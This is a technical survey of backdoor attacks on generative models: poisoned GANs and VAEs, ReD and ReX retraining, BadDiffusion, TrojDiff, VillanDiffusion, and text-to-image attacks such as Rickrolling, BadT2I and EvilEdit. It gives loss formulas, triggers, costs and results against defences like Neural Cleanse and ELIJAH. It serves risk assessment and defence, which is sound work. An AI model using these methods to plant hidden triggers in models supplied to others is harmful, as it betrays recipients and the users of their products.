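Two well-known defences for classifiers did not help. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean inputs, but no amount of pruning gave both good accuracy and a low attack success rate. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that any picture can be pushed into with an unusually small change, but it did not flag the classifiers.

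Aiken and colleagues designed their own attack for the same route. Their generator reacts to a small pattern in the noise during part of the denoising process, and only when the user requests a particular class. Random noise sometimes comes close enough to the pattern by chance, so nobody has to insert it. Smaller patterns occur by chance more often, so the supplier has some control over how often the generator produces malicious outputs. In one test on German traffic signs, halving the pattern's width and height raised the share of malicious outputs from about 1% to about 15%.

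The researchers marked the malicious pictures with a magenta square so that they could count them automatically. In the three versions of the attack they tried, a request for the chosen class sometimes produced a marked picture of one particular other class, of the same class, or of any class. The researchers then trained classifiers entirely on generated pictures. The table shows the results for the standard, slower way of running a diffusion model. Attack success is the share of marked test pictures for which the classifier gave the attacker's answer.

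| Test pictures | What the marked picture shows | Marked pictures among those of the chosen class | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One other class | 28.5% | −1.4 | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same class | 8.8% | −1.0 | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any class | 15.0% | −1.3 | 95.0% |
| German traffic signs | One other class | 22.3% | −0.4 | 80.3% |
| German traffic signs | Same class | 11.5% | +0.1 | 28.4% |
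| German traffic signs | Any class | 6.2% | −0.6 | 98.5% |
| North American traffic signs | One other class | 2.7% | −0.7 | 100% |
| North American traffic signs | Same class | 11.7% | −0.9 | 64.4% |
| North American traffic signs | Any class | 18.4% | −0.7 | 86.9% |

The 100% result is the most worrying for anyone who plans to check generated data by eye. At a rate of 2.7%, about 27 of the 1,000 pictures of the chosen class would have contained the square, in a training set of 40,000. With a faster sampling method, attack success ranged from 18% to 99%, and accuracy fell by up to 4.7 points. (The paper's text puts the loss on CIFAR-10 at about 12%, which does not match its own table.)

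In one version, the researchers wanted the classifier to misread only marked pictures of a single class, but it also misread marked pictures of other classes. They conclude that the method cannot yet deliver such a narrow attack. This helps a recipient slightly, because a fault that affects many classes is easier to come across.

Aiken and colleagues also tried ELIJAH, an existing defence that uses optimisation to search for an input that would act as a trigger, a method called trigger inversion. At its original setting, it recovered a working trigger in none of 15 attempts on CIFAR-10, all 15 on the German signs and 12 of 15 on the North American signs. Many recovered triggers had only a modest effect, and the defender had to repeat the search for every class and inspect the pictures.

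Both attacks still require the attacker to put a mark in an image that the finished classifier reads. This is easy if the classifier accepts uploaded files, and a sticker might be enough for a traffic-sign reader, although neither team tested one. Generated pictures also made up at least half of the training data in every experiment, so it is unclear how well the attacks would work if the recipient added only a few to its training data. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that the evidence comes almost entirely from diffusion models. It is still unknown whether the results carry over to flow-based generators, a related type.

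### Placing a particular use

A recipient can estimate its exposure by asking who controls the input and where the outputs go. If a generator serves several purposes, the recipient should check it as thoroughly as the most exposed purpose requires.

| Use | Who controls the input | Where the outputs go | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrations made in-house, with the recipient's own seeds and prompts | Its own staff | To an editor who looks at each one | The supplier reveals the backdoor and the recipient has to withdraw the model |
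| The same work, run with the supplier's sample code | Partly the supplier, if the code fixes the seed | To an editor, or straight into a product | The target output appears without anyone having asked for it |
| Public text-to-image service | Anyone who can type a prompt | Straight to users | Outsiders produce illegal or offensive images at will under the recipient's name |
| Image service that accepts guide pictures | Anyone who can upload a picture | Straight to users | A mark in the uploaded picture overrides a harmless prompt |
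| Artificial records in place of personal data | Analysts, or partners who receive the generator itself | To researchers, partners or the public | Someone with the trigger extracts real people's data |
| Training data for another model | The recipient alone | Into a classifier or other product | The finished product obeys a mark known to the attacker, for instance by misreading a traffic sign |

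## How GANs and variational autoencoders are tampered with

A dishonest supplier has to make one network behave in two ways. The simplest methods are to poison the training data or to build a separate path into the network, and both leave traces that a careful recipient can find. Since 2020, researchers have published better methods for GANs and variational autoencoders. Some require a full training set and the skill to train a generator, while others require only a copy of a trained model.

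### Poisoned training data

The attacker in *BadNets* added marked images with false labels to the training data. A classifier learns from pairs of an input and a label, so an attacker can put the trigger in the input and the wrong answer in the label. The same approach fails for a GAN because its training data contain only outputs, with no latent input z attached. If a supplier adds devil's faces to a set of handwritten digits, the generator learns to draw devil's faces some of the time, but the training data don't link them to a particular z.

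A generator trained on n legitimate images and p target images should learn to produce targets in a share p/(p + n) of its outputs. Rawat and colleagues needed a share of at least 10% before the targets came out reasonably well. For a training set of 60,000 digits, that means adding about 6,667 devil's faces. About one in ten ordinary outputs would then be a devil's face, so a recipient who looked at 50 samples would have a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one. The added images also made the training unstable.

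*Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (Jin and Li, 2022) studies GANs that several hospitals train jointly. Poisoned training images with a mark covering less than 0.5% of the picture were enough to corrupt the shared model, which is closer to sabotage than to planting a hidden behaviour.

Poisoning works much better when the generator takes an image as its input. *BadSR* (2025) describes an attack on super-resolution models, which turn a small picture into a larger, sharper one. These models train on pairs of small and large pictures, so the attacker adds the trigger to some of the small ones and replaces the matching large ones with the target image. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) covers attacks on image-to-image networks more generally. Someone who receives an image-enhancement tool therefore cannot assume that poisoning would show up in its ordinary outputs.

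### A separate path through the network

The other simple method is the crude attack with a second generator and a switch:

$$G^*(z) = \begin{cases} G_{\text{target}}(z) & \text{if } z \in \operatorname{supp} P_{\text{trigger}}, \\ G(z) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The supplier needs a finished generator G and a second generator that produces the target, but not G's training data. Attack stealth is perfect, but the network contains a branch and a test on its input that an untampered generator would not need.

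Rawat and colleagues consider the fork easy to detect, but someone has to recognise it. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) report in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* that earlier studies found backdoors in a model's structure hard to detect even in simpler networks. They consider detection harder still in complex models that handle both images and text. The hidden path in their attack was a small addition to one layer, so a whole second generator should be easier to spot. Retraining a model does not replace inspecting its structure. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), malicious logic in the structure can survive even if the recipient resets the weights and retrains on clean data.

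### BAAAN and its two discriminators

Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, found a way to tie the target to the trigger without a fork. They gave the GAN a second discriminator. The ordinary one, D, compares legitimate images with the generator's outputs x̂ for ordinary latent inputs. The other, D_bd, compares target images with the outputs x̂_bd for triggered inputs. The generator learns to fool both by maximising

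$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(\hat{x})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D_{\text{bd}}(\hat{x}_{\text{bd}})].$$

Each discriminator judges the outputs for only one kind of input, so the generator learns which latent inputs should produce which images. The researchers triggered the backdoor by setting a single number in the latent input to −100, a value that ordinary sampling practically never produces.

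Salem and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrity portraits). When triggered, the generators were supposed to produce only the digits 0 to 4 for MNIST, only cars, birds and planes for CIFAR-10, and only women for CelebA. On ordinary inputs, the tampered GANs had FIDs of 4.4 on MNIST, 8.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CelebA. Compared with those of clean GANs, the MNIST score was 0.8% worse, the CIFAR-10 score 1.25% better and the CelebA score about 2% better.

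These targets were all part of the legitimate data, which presumably made them easier to learn. In a harder test, a GAN for CIFAR-10 pictures had to produce handwritten digits when triggered. Its FID was 4.6 on triggered inputs and 8.7 on ordinary inputs, about 3.4% and 1.6% worse than a clean GAN's. An FID of 8.7 was an improvement in the earlier test, so the two tests' clean GANs must have had different scores. A recipient can't conclude anything from a gap of one or two per cent.

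The supplier needs both sets of images, the computing power to train a GAN from scratch and the skill to keep three networks in balance. It cannot use the method on a finished generator. When Rawat and colleagues tried BAAAN on their own GANs, it reproduced the target image well but degraded ordinary outputs more than Salem and colleagues had found. The FID rose from 7.7 to 9.7 on MNIST and from 51.4 to 54.3 on CIFAR-10.

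Salem and colleagues also tampered with autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. During part of the training, they added a coloured square to the input as the trigger and replaced the correct output with a target image. When the target was one fixed image, the error on triggered inputs was practically zero. When the target was the input with its colours inverted, the mean squared error for portraits was 0.0036, compared with 0.0031 for portraits without the square. The error without the square was only 0.0004 higher than a clean model's. The researchers warn that such a backdoor could let someone evade a fraud detector built on an autoencoder.

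### One loss for both aims

Rawat and colleagues combined the attacker's two aims in a single loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}.$$

The stealth term grows when ordinary outputs go wrong, and the fidelity term grows when triggered outputs miss the target. The positive number λ sets how much the fidelity term counts. For that term, the researchers use the squared-error distance

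$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} = \mathbb{E}_{Z^* \sim P_{\text{trigger}}}\big[\|G^*(Z^*) - \rho(Z^*)\|^2\big],$$

where ρ assigns a target output to each trigger. With one trigger and one target image, this is simply the distance between two images. The term supplies the link between input and output that poisoned training images lack.

The same idea can also help owners recognise stolen copies of their models. Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, trained GANs to put a logo on the image whenever the latent input contained a secret trigger. To the ordinary GAN loss they added a term, weighted by λ, that penalises errors in the logo. This did no measurable harm to ordinary images, and on CIFAR-10 the FID was 24.8 with the ownership mark and 26.5 without it. A recipient who discovers a trigger may therefore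 have found an ownership mark rather than an attack, so it is reasonable to ask suppliers to disclose such marks in advance.

Ong and colleagues also measured the trade-off that λ controls. When they raised λ from 0.1 to 10, the logo's similarity to the intended one rose from 0.926 to 0.982, where 1 is a perfect match, but the FID rose from 25.9 to 47.4. A supplier that wants a near-perfect target can thus damage the ordinary outputs. Rawat and colleagues found their attacks less sensitive to λ, with good results over a hundredfold range. They attribute this to the large capacity of their GANs and expect much smaller models to need more careful tuning.

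### Training from scratch, retraining and adding units

Rawat and colleagues use the combined loss in three methods, which differ in the stealth term and in the weights that the supplier trains.

**TrAIL**, short for training with adversarial loss, trains the tampered generator from scratch. The stealth term is the loss an honest supplier would use, such as the generator's usual loss in a GAN. The supplier needs everything an honest developer does, including the full training data, a suitable loss function and network structure, computing power and expertise. The original developer or a hired contractor would have all this, but someone who only repackages other people's models would not.

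**ReD**, or retraining with distillation, starts from a finished honest generator G. Distillation means training one network to imitate another. The supplier makes a copy, G*, and continues training it with the stealth term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P_{\text{sample}}}\big[\|G^*(Z) - G(Z)\|^2\big].$$

The original generator gives the correct output for every ordinary input, and the supplier can draw as many inputs as it likes, so the supplier needs no training data and doesn't need to know how the developer trained the original. The copy starts out identical to the original, so the stealth term is zero. The fidelity term then pushes the weights towards the target, while the stealth term penalises any change to the other outputs.

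**ReX**, or retraining with expansion, uses the same loss but leaves the original weights as they are. The supplier chooses several consecutive layers, adds new units to them and trains only the weights of the new units. In the first of these layers, the new units read the same input as the old ones. In the layers between the first and the last, old and new units do not interact, so the weight matrix has the form

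$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W^* \end{pmatrix},$$

with the original weights in W and the new ones in W*. In the last of the chosen layers, the contributions of the old and new units add up. The new units must contribute almost nothing on ordinary inputs and enough to produce the target when the trigger arrives.

Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and the supplier doubles both. The matrix grows from 10,000 to 40,000 weights, and 20,000 of them are zeros in two square blocks. A recipient with white-box access can look for these blocks.

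Like ReD, ReX requires a finished generator but no training data, so an uploader's lack of data is no reassurance.

### Results on digits and small pictures

Rawat and colleagues tried the methods on small DCGANs, an early type of GAN, with a little over 2.3 million weights. They used the devil's face as the target and drew the triggers at random from the sampling distribution. In the table, target distance is the squared-error distance between the triggered output and the target. The last column gives the average distance between the ordinary outputs of the tampered and original generators, so it applies only to methods that start from an original generator. The Inception Score is another automatic measure of image quality, where higher is better.

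| Training images | Generator | Target distance | FID | Inception Score | Change in ordinary outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Honest | – | 7.676 | 2.524 | 0 |
| MNIST | BAAAN | 0.143 | 9.712 | 2.398 | – |
| MNIST | TrAIL | 0.156 | 7.878 | 2.412 | – |
| MNIST | ReD | 0.008 | 7.040 | 2.507 | 0.110 |
| MNIST | ReX | 0.407 | 6.984 | 2.492 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest | – | 51.425 | 5.081 | 0 |
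| CIFAR-10 | BAAAN | 1.023 | 54.311 | 4.981 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | TrAIL | 2.261 | 53.561 | 5.117 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ReD | 0.0029 | 51.524 | 5.094 | 1.313 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReX | 0.0030 | 51.625 | 5.054 | 0.0028 |

All the attacks came very close to the target. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so even the largest distance, 2.261, is less than 0.001 per number. ReD and ReX barely changed the FID on CIFAR-10, and TrAIL raised it by about 4%.

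On MNIST, a recipient who went by the FID would have preferred both retrained generators to the honest one. The ReX result shows how little that ranking means. Its outputs were almost identical to the original generator's, yet its FID was 9% lower, so nearly all of that gap must come from the measurement. (Another table in the paper gives the change in ordinary outputs for this attack as 0.084 instead of 0.005, but that is also negligible.)

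The attacks also worked on a variational autoencoder that generates digits and has only 195,000 weights, so even a small generator can hold one hidden image. The target distance was about 0.04 for ReD, 0.5 for ReX and 2.0 for TrAIL. The FID rose from 35.8 to at most 36.5.

TrAIL was the least reliable method. With an all-zero trigger, the digit generator's FID jumped to 277.5, and the CIFAR-10 generator missed the target by a distance of 257. Rawat and colleagues found no value of λ that solved the problem. ReD and ReX worked with every kind of trigger the researchers tried.

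### A whole class of hidden outputs

In most of these experiments, the backdoor produced a single image. A supplier that wants to hide a collection of personal records, for example, needs a backdoor that produces many different outputs. Rawat and colleagues tested such a backdoor with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, which they inverted to make the backgrounds white. The tampered generator had to produce digits from ordinary inputs and clothing from triggered ones.

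An input counted as triggered if the first 50 of its 100 numbers were zero, and the other 50 determined which garment appeared. The researchers trained a separate GAN on the clothing pictures and used it as ρ in the fidelity term, to define the correct output for each triggered input. To do the same, a supplier would need the untampered digit generator and either data of the target class or a generator for it.

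The triggered outputs had an FID of 0.97 for ReD and 3.67 for ReX, measured against real clothing pictures. The separate clothing GAN scored 0.41. Rawat and colleagues suspect that ReX did worse because its added units had to learn the whole difference between digits and clothes.

However, ReD disturbed the ordinary digits much more than when it hid a single image. The average distance from the original outputs was 17.3, over 150 times the single-image figure, compared with 0.86 for ReX. The digit and clothing images are all 28 by 28 pixels, so it remains open whether a supplier could hide a varied class of detailed photographs this way.

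### Piano music and portraits

Rawat and colleagues also attacked two published generators that other people had trained. One was a WaveGAN, a GAN for sound, which produces one-second excerpts of Bach piano music, each as a list of 16,384 numbers. They chose ten triggers and used a one-second drum sound as the target. ReD and ReX came about equally close to the target, at distances of 0.43 and 0.42.

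ReX and ReD differed greatly in stealth. ReX changed the ordinary piano excerpts by an average distance of 1.4, while ReD changed them by 3,029, or about 0.18 for each of the 16,384 numbers. The researchers report no listening test, so it is unclear whether a customer would have heard the difference. The result for ReX is more convincing.

The other was StyleGAN, the portrait generator with 26.2 million weights. The target was a picture of a stop sign, and the trigger was a random draw of 512 numbers. StyleGAN normally copies one list of numbers to 18 places in the network. The researchers already had 18 different lists that make the original network draw the stop sign. They replaced the copying step with a trained layer that outputs 18 identical lists for ordinary inputs and the stop-sign lists for the trigger.

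This layer has 512 inputs and 18 × 512 = 9,216 outputs, which adds about 4.7 million weights, or 18% of the original number. Rawat and colleagues consider this increase substantial but not enough to raise immediate suspicion. Unlike the widened layers in the small GANs, the new layer has no telltale blocks of zeros.

The attack took less than one day on a V100 data-centre graphics processor, compared with more than 41 days to train StyleGAN from scratch. At two dollars per processor-hour, the attack would cost less than 48 dollars.

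The stop sign was easy to recognise, though it had visible flaws in the middle and along the bottom. These came from the 18 lists, not from the tampering. Across 10,000 ordinary portraits, pixel values changed by just over 2% on average. Rawat and colleagues give no FID for the tampered StyleGAN. They also tested only one target image on it, so the case does not show that a supplier could hide a whole class of outputs in a large generator.

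Work by another team supports the claim that altering a large trained GAN takes little computation. In *PTW*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) added invisible watermarks to the outputs of three later versions of StyleGAN. They trained a copy of each generator to embed the watermark while staying close to the frozen original, much as ReD does with a backdoor. This took less than an hour and needed no training data, whereas earlier methods had to train the generator from scratch for more than a month on one processor. The watermark appears in every image and has no trigger, so this work is not evidence that a backdoor would stay hidden.

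Direct replications of ReD and ReX are harder to find, although Rawat and colleagues have published the notebooks and models for the StyleGAN and WaveGAN attacks. *How to Backdoor Consistency Models?* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2024) is the nearest test on a newer kind of generator. Consistency models are related to diffusion models and can turn noise into an image in a single step, as GANs do. The researchers fine-tuned them to produce a fixed picture when a particular noise pattern was added to the input. Without the pattern, the models produced images with an FID close to that of a clean model. The images were at most 64 by 64 pixels, so the test does not show how well such attacks work on large current models either.

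Variational autoencoders are still used as parts of larger systems. Stable Diffusion uses one to encode pictures into a compact latent form and to decode that form back into pictures. The attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) places its trigger in the latent form. Neither Rawat and colleagues nor Salem and colleagues tampered with a decoder inside such a system.

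## How diffusion models are tampered with

Backdoor methods for GANs tie a latent input directly to a finished output. A diffusion model's training has no such pairs, because the network learns only to predict the noise in a partly noisy image and takes as many as 1,000 steps to generate the finished picture. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) gives this as a reason why BAAAN's method, which trains on pairs of triggered inputs and target outputs, does not transfer directly. To plant a backdoor, a supplier has to change what the network learns at every noise level.

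Researchers worked out how to backdoor diffusion models between late 2022 and 2024. Some of their attacks put the trigger in the starting noise, others in the prompt. These attacks now serve mainly as baselines, but newer ones still build on them.

### BadDiffusion and the shifted noise

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced BadDiffusion, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. Honest training uses noisy images of the form √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1−ᾱₜ) ε, where x₀ is an image and ε is noise. For a share of the training examples, BadDiffusion replaces the image with the attacker's target x₀* and adds a third ingredient, an image r that contains the trigger:

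$$x^*_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^*_0 + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

As √ᾱₜ shrinks towards zero, an ordinary image becomes pure noise ε, while the target becomes r + ε, which is noise with the trigger added. The network learns to reverse both processes, so it generates an ordinary image from ε and the target from r + ε.

The table follows one example pixel at four noise levels, on a scale where −1 is black and 1 is white. The target is black at this pixel (−1) and the trigger is white (1). An ordinary picture has a light grey of 0.2 there, and the random noise is 0.5. Generation runs down the table and training runs up it.

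| √ᾱₜ | √(1−ᾱₜ) | Ordinary pixel | Pixel with trigger and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.46 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | −1.00 |

The generation software takes no notice of the trigger. At each step it asks the network for the noise, subtracts part of the answer and rescales the result:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\hat\epsilon\right) + \text{fresh noise},$$

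where ε̂ is the network's answer and αₜ is the ratio of ᾱₜ to its value one step earlier. BadDiffusion changes the answer that counts as correct. For ordinary examples it is still ε. For poisoned ones it is

$$\epsilon + c_t\,r, \qquad c_t = \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t},$$

so the software removes a little of the trigger along with the noise.

The last two steps of the example start from the triggered value of 0.20 at √ᾱₜ = 0.6. αₜ is 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625, which makes the trigger term cₜ about 0.457. The network outputs 0.5 + 0.457 = 0.957. The software subtracts 0.547 times that number and divides by 0.75, which gives −0.43. Without the trigger term, the result would have been −0.10. If we leave out the fresh noise for simplicity, the pixel now contains noise of 0.281 and the new cₜ is 0.333, so the network outputs 0.615. The software subtracts 0.6 times that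 number and divides by 0.8, which gives the target, −1.00. Fresh noise would change the intermediate values but not the final one, as long as the network's outputs are correct.

Real models take many smaller steps, and a real network cannot identify the route from one pixel, since a value of 0.20 can also occur on the ordinary route. It takes the whole image as input, and the trigger's pattern shifts many pixels at once. The shifted route is also no harder in principle than the ordinary one, because subtracting r from both sides of the formula for x*ₜ gives the ordinary noising formula for the image x₀* − r.

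Chou and colleagues considered a user who downloads a published model, measures its FID and accepts it if the score is as good as advertised. They fine-tuned two models released by Google. For the one that generates small CIFAR-10 images, they used a grey box or a stop sign as the trigger. Poisoning 5% of the training examples was enough to implant the backdoor for most combinations of trigger and target. The attack took fifty passes through the data, or ten in some cases. With the grey box and less than 30% poisoned data, the FID was better than before the attack, so the tampered model would have passed the user's test.

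The other model generates portraits of 256 by 256 pixels. When a pair of glasses was added to the starting noise, it generated a cartoon cat instead. This required poisoning 20% of the data. Even with 50% of the data poisoned, the model's FID, a measure of image quality, was about 10% better than the original model's.

The attacker needs the finished weights, control over the training and a set of ordinary images. Chou and colleagues used the original training data for these images. The attacker doesn't need to change the software that runs the model. Outsiders seldom have access to the starting noise. However, Chou and colleagues also had tampered models repair damaged pictures, and the target appeared whenever the damaged picture contained the trigger. If a recipient offers picture repair to the public, outsiders can submit pictures that contain the trigger.

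### How TrojDiff differs

TrojDiff came out a few months after BadDiffusion and appeared at the same conference. Its triggered noise is a blend instead of a sum. With δ for the trigger image and γ for a number between 0 and 1, generation starts from

$$(1-\gamma)\,\delta + \gamma\,\epsilon.$$

Chen and colleagues set γ to 0.6 and used a picture of Hello Kitty as δ. In the one-pixel example, the starting value would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 1.5 for BadDiffusion. They chose the blend because the model expects values roughly between −1 and 1, and adding a trigger changes that range.

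*Diff-Cleanse* (2024) describes each attack as a sum of the same three parts, with different weights. In TrojDiff, the trigger part is the scaled image (1−γ)δ.

| Attack | Weight of the target | Weight of the noise | Weight of the trigger part |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | √ᾱₜ | √(1−ᾱₜ) | 1−√ᾱₜ |
| TrojDiff | √ᾱₜ | γ√(1−ᾱₜ) | √(1−ᾱₜ) |

According to the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), BadDiffusion uses the existing noise schedule to determine how much of the trigger to add at each noising step, while TrojDiff calculates a separate schedule for the trigger.

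The more important difference for a recipient is in the generation software. TrojDiff's attacker processes triggered inputs with a modified procedure that uses the trigger and γ at every step. An attacker who can add an image to the noise but can't change the recipient's software therefore can't run the attack as published. A recipient who runs the supplier's code loses this protection.

TrojDiff also showed that a backdoor can make a diffusion model produce a whole class of images as well as a single picture. Chen and colleagues tested three targets on a CIFAR-10 model. These were horses, which are one of the dataset's ten classes, handwritten eights, which are not in the dataset, and a single picture of Mickey Mouse. With the blended trigger, a classifier recognised 90.1% of the triggered outputs as horses, about the same as its 90.0% for real horse pictures. It recognised 99.3% of the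 outputs as eights when those were the target. The copies of Mickey Mouse were practically exact, with an average squared error of 0.00001 per value. On ordinary inputs, the backdoored models had FIDs between 4.59 and 4.81, compared with 4.60 for a model without a backdoor that had the same amount of extra training.

The attack was less successful when the trigger was too faint. When Hello Kitty made up only 10% of the blend, the success rate for horses fell to 83.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network is then less able to distinguish triggered noise from ordinary noise.

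### The choice of sampler

A sampler is the procedure that turns noise into an image, and a recipient can usually choose among several for the same model. The original sampler adds fresh noise at each step. Many faster ones add none, so the starting noise fully determines the image.

BadDiffusion was made for the original kind and works badly with the others. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, explain why. A sampler without fresh noise applies the network's answer at only half the strength, because it has no added noise to compensate for. The trigger's share of the answer gets halved too, so each step shifts the image only half as far towards the target as it should. The remedy is to double that share during training. In their general formula, the trigger term carries the factor

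$$\frac{2}{1+\zeta},$$

where ζ is 1 for samplers with fresh noise and 0 for those without.

VillanDiffusion treats BadDiffusion as a special case. It allows any schedule for the image, the noise and the trigger, so it also covers score-based models, a related family that keeps the image at full strength and only increases the noise. Chou and colleagues tested seven unmodified samplers on CIFAR-10, and about 10% poisoned data was enough for a successful attack. Even with 90% poisoned data, the quality of clean images, measured by FID, was only about 10% worse than a clean model's. A test on portraits needed 20% poisoned data and raised the FID by 25% to 85%. Chou and colleagues believe longer training would reduce this increase.

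In *BackdoorDM*, a later benchmark, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) re-ran nine attacks under common conditions and also found that changing the sampler can weaken a backdoor. When they switched a BadDiffusion model to DDIM, a popular fast sampler, the average squared error between triggered outputs and the target rose from 0.02 to 0.36. For a VillanDiffusion model that they had trained for the original sampler, the error rose from 0.03 to 0.14 with three other samplers. TrojDiff's error stayed at 0.07.

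A recipient who changes the sampler may disable a backdoor without knowing it was there. This is not a reliable defense, because the supplier can see which samplers are popular and train the backdoor to work with one of them.

### From the prompt to the picture

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, which converts the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a denoiser, which predicts the noise. The denoiser receives the embeddings through cross-attention layers, which multiply them by trained weight matrices and use the results to determine which parts of the prompt influence which parts of the picture. An attacker can tamper with the text encoder, the embeddings, the cross-attention matrices or the rest of the denoiser.

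VillanDiffusion includes a prompt attack that leaves the text encoder alone. Because the prompt already carries the trigger, the noise needs no shift. The training loss for the denoiser is simply

$$\eta_c\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, p)\|^2 + \eta_p\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x^*_t, t, p^*)\|^2.$$

In the first term, the network ε_θ predicts the noise in an ordinary picture given the ordinary prompt p. In the second, it predicts the noise in the target picture, added in the ordinary way, given a prompt p* that contains the trigger. The weights η set how much each term counts.

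Chou and colleagues backdoored Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ten triggers, with a picture of a cat as one of the target images. They trained only a LoRA adapter, so a supplier could distribute the backdoor as a small add-on file. The results depended on how much the trigger changed the prompt's embedding. The invented word "mignneko" changed it a great deal, and the attack worked well on both datasets of captioned pictures. The word "anonymous" worked for portraits but not for a set of 833 Pokémon pictures, where it barely changed the embeddings. A denoiser that receives nearly the same embedding with and without the trigger can't distinguish the two cases, so it tends to produce the target for prompts without the trigger too, which ordinary testing could expose.

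### Four places to alter a text-to-image model

Each of the following attacks changes a different part of the model. The descriptions come from Lin and colleagues, who implemented all of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

**The text encoder.** *Rickrolling the Artist* (2023) was one of the earliest attacks on text-to-image models. It trains only the encoder, so that a prompt containing a certain non-Latin character gets the embedding of a description the attacker has chosen. In the benchmark, the character replaced the letter o, a change that a reader may overlook. To carry out the attack, a supplier needs the encoder's weights and many prompts, but no images. The denoiser is unchanged and draws what the altered embedding describes, so a recipient who compares only the denoiser with the original developer's file will miss the backdoor.

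**The denoiser.** BadT2I, also from 2023, retrains the denoiser, the model that draws the picture. The tampered model learns to respond to a prompt containing the trigger as a clean copy would respond to the attacker's target prompt. BadT2I defines three kinds of target, which are a patch of pixels, a different object and a different style. The supplier needs the denoiser's weights, hundreds of examples and several hours on a graphics processor. Lin and colleagues used a zero-width space as the trigger, which takes up no room on the screen. A service can strip such characters from prompts, but this doesn't stop a trigger made of ordinary words.

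Personalisation methods use a handful of pictures to teach a model to draw something it has never seen, such as a user's own dog, and attach the concept to a new word. An attack from 2024 uses the same methods but supplies the wrong pictures. In the benchmark, six examples taught the model to draw a cat in response to "[V] dog", where [V] is the new word. The attacker needs so few examples because personalisation methods are designed to work with little data. One version of the attack uses textual inversion, which learns an embedding for the new word and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The other uses DreamBooth, which retrains the model itself.

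**The cross-attention weights.** EvilEdit, from 2024, involves no training on examples. It edits the matrices that multiply the embeddings, so that the trigger phrase produces the same result as the target phrase used to:

$$W^* e_{\text{trigger}} \approx W e_{\text{target}},$$

where W is an original matrix, W* the edited one and e the embedding of a phrase. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with (1, 0) for the trigger and (0, 1) for the target, and W were the single row (3, 7). The trigger would yield 3 and the target 7. Changing the row to (7, 7) makes both yield 7. A third phrase with the embedding (0.5, 1) would also change, from 8.5 to 10.5. An edit of this kind can therefore spill over to phrases that resemble the trigger, and a careful attacker has to keep the spillover small. The supplier needs to be able to write to the weights, and nothing else. In the benchmark the trigger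 was "beautiful dog", which a customer might type with no bad intent.

### A common description

Lin and colleagues describe all these attacks with one loss. In the notation used for GANs, where G is the original model and G* the tampered one, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}},$$

with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} = \sum \|G^*(p_{\text{trigger}}, \epsilon) - R(G(p_{\text{target}}, \epsilon))\|^2,$$

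$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} = \sum \|G^*(p, \epsilon_{\text{trigger}}) - R(G(p, \epsilon_{\text{target}}))\|^2,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}} = \sum \|G^*(p, \epsilon) - G(p, \epsilon)\|^2.$$

The prompt term makes the tampered model respond to a triggered prompt as the original model would to the target prompt. For example, the prompt "a beautiful dog on a beach" should yield the original's picture for "a cat on a beach". The noise term does the same for triggers in the starting noise. R is any change the attacker makes to the resulting picture, such as pasting on a patch or substituting a fixed image. Often R leaves the picture unchanged. The utility term keeps ordinary outputs close to the original's. It has the same form as the stealth term in ReD, the attack that retrains a finished GAN.

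A noise attack on a model without prompts sets *a* to zero. Rickrolling, BadT2I and EvilEdit set *b* to zero. The formula describes the intended result of an attack, which isn't always what the attack computes. BadDiffusion, for instance, compares only predictions of noise during training, not finished pictures.

The benchmark sorts the targets into five types:

- a fixed image, which appears whatever else the input contains;
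- a patch, which the model inserts into an otherwise ordinary picture;
- an added object, such as a zebra next to the dog, or three dogs instead of one;
- a replaced object, such as a cat where the prompt asks for a dog;
- an added style, such as black and white.

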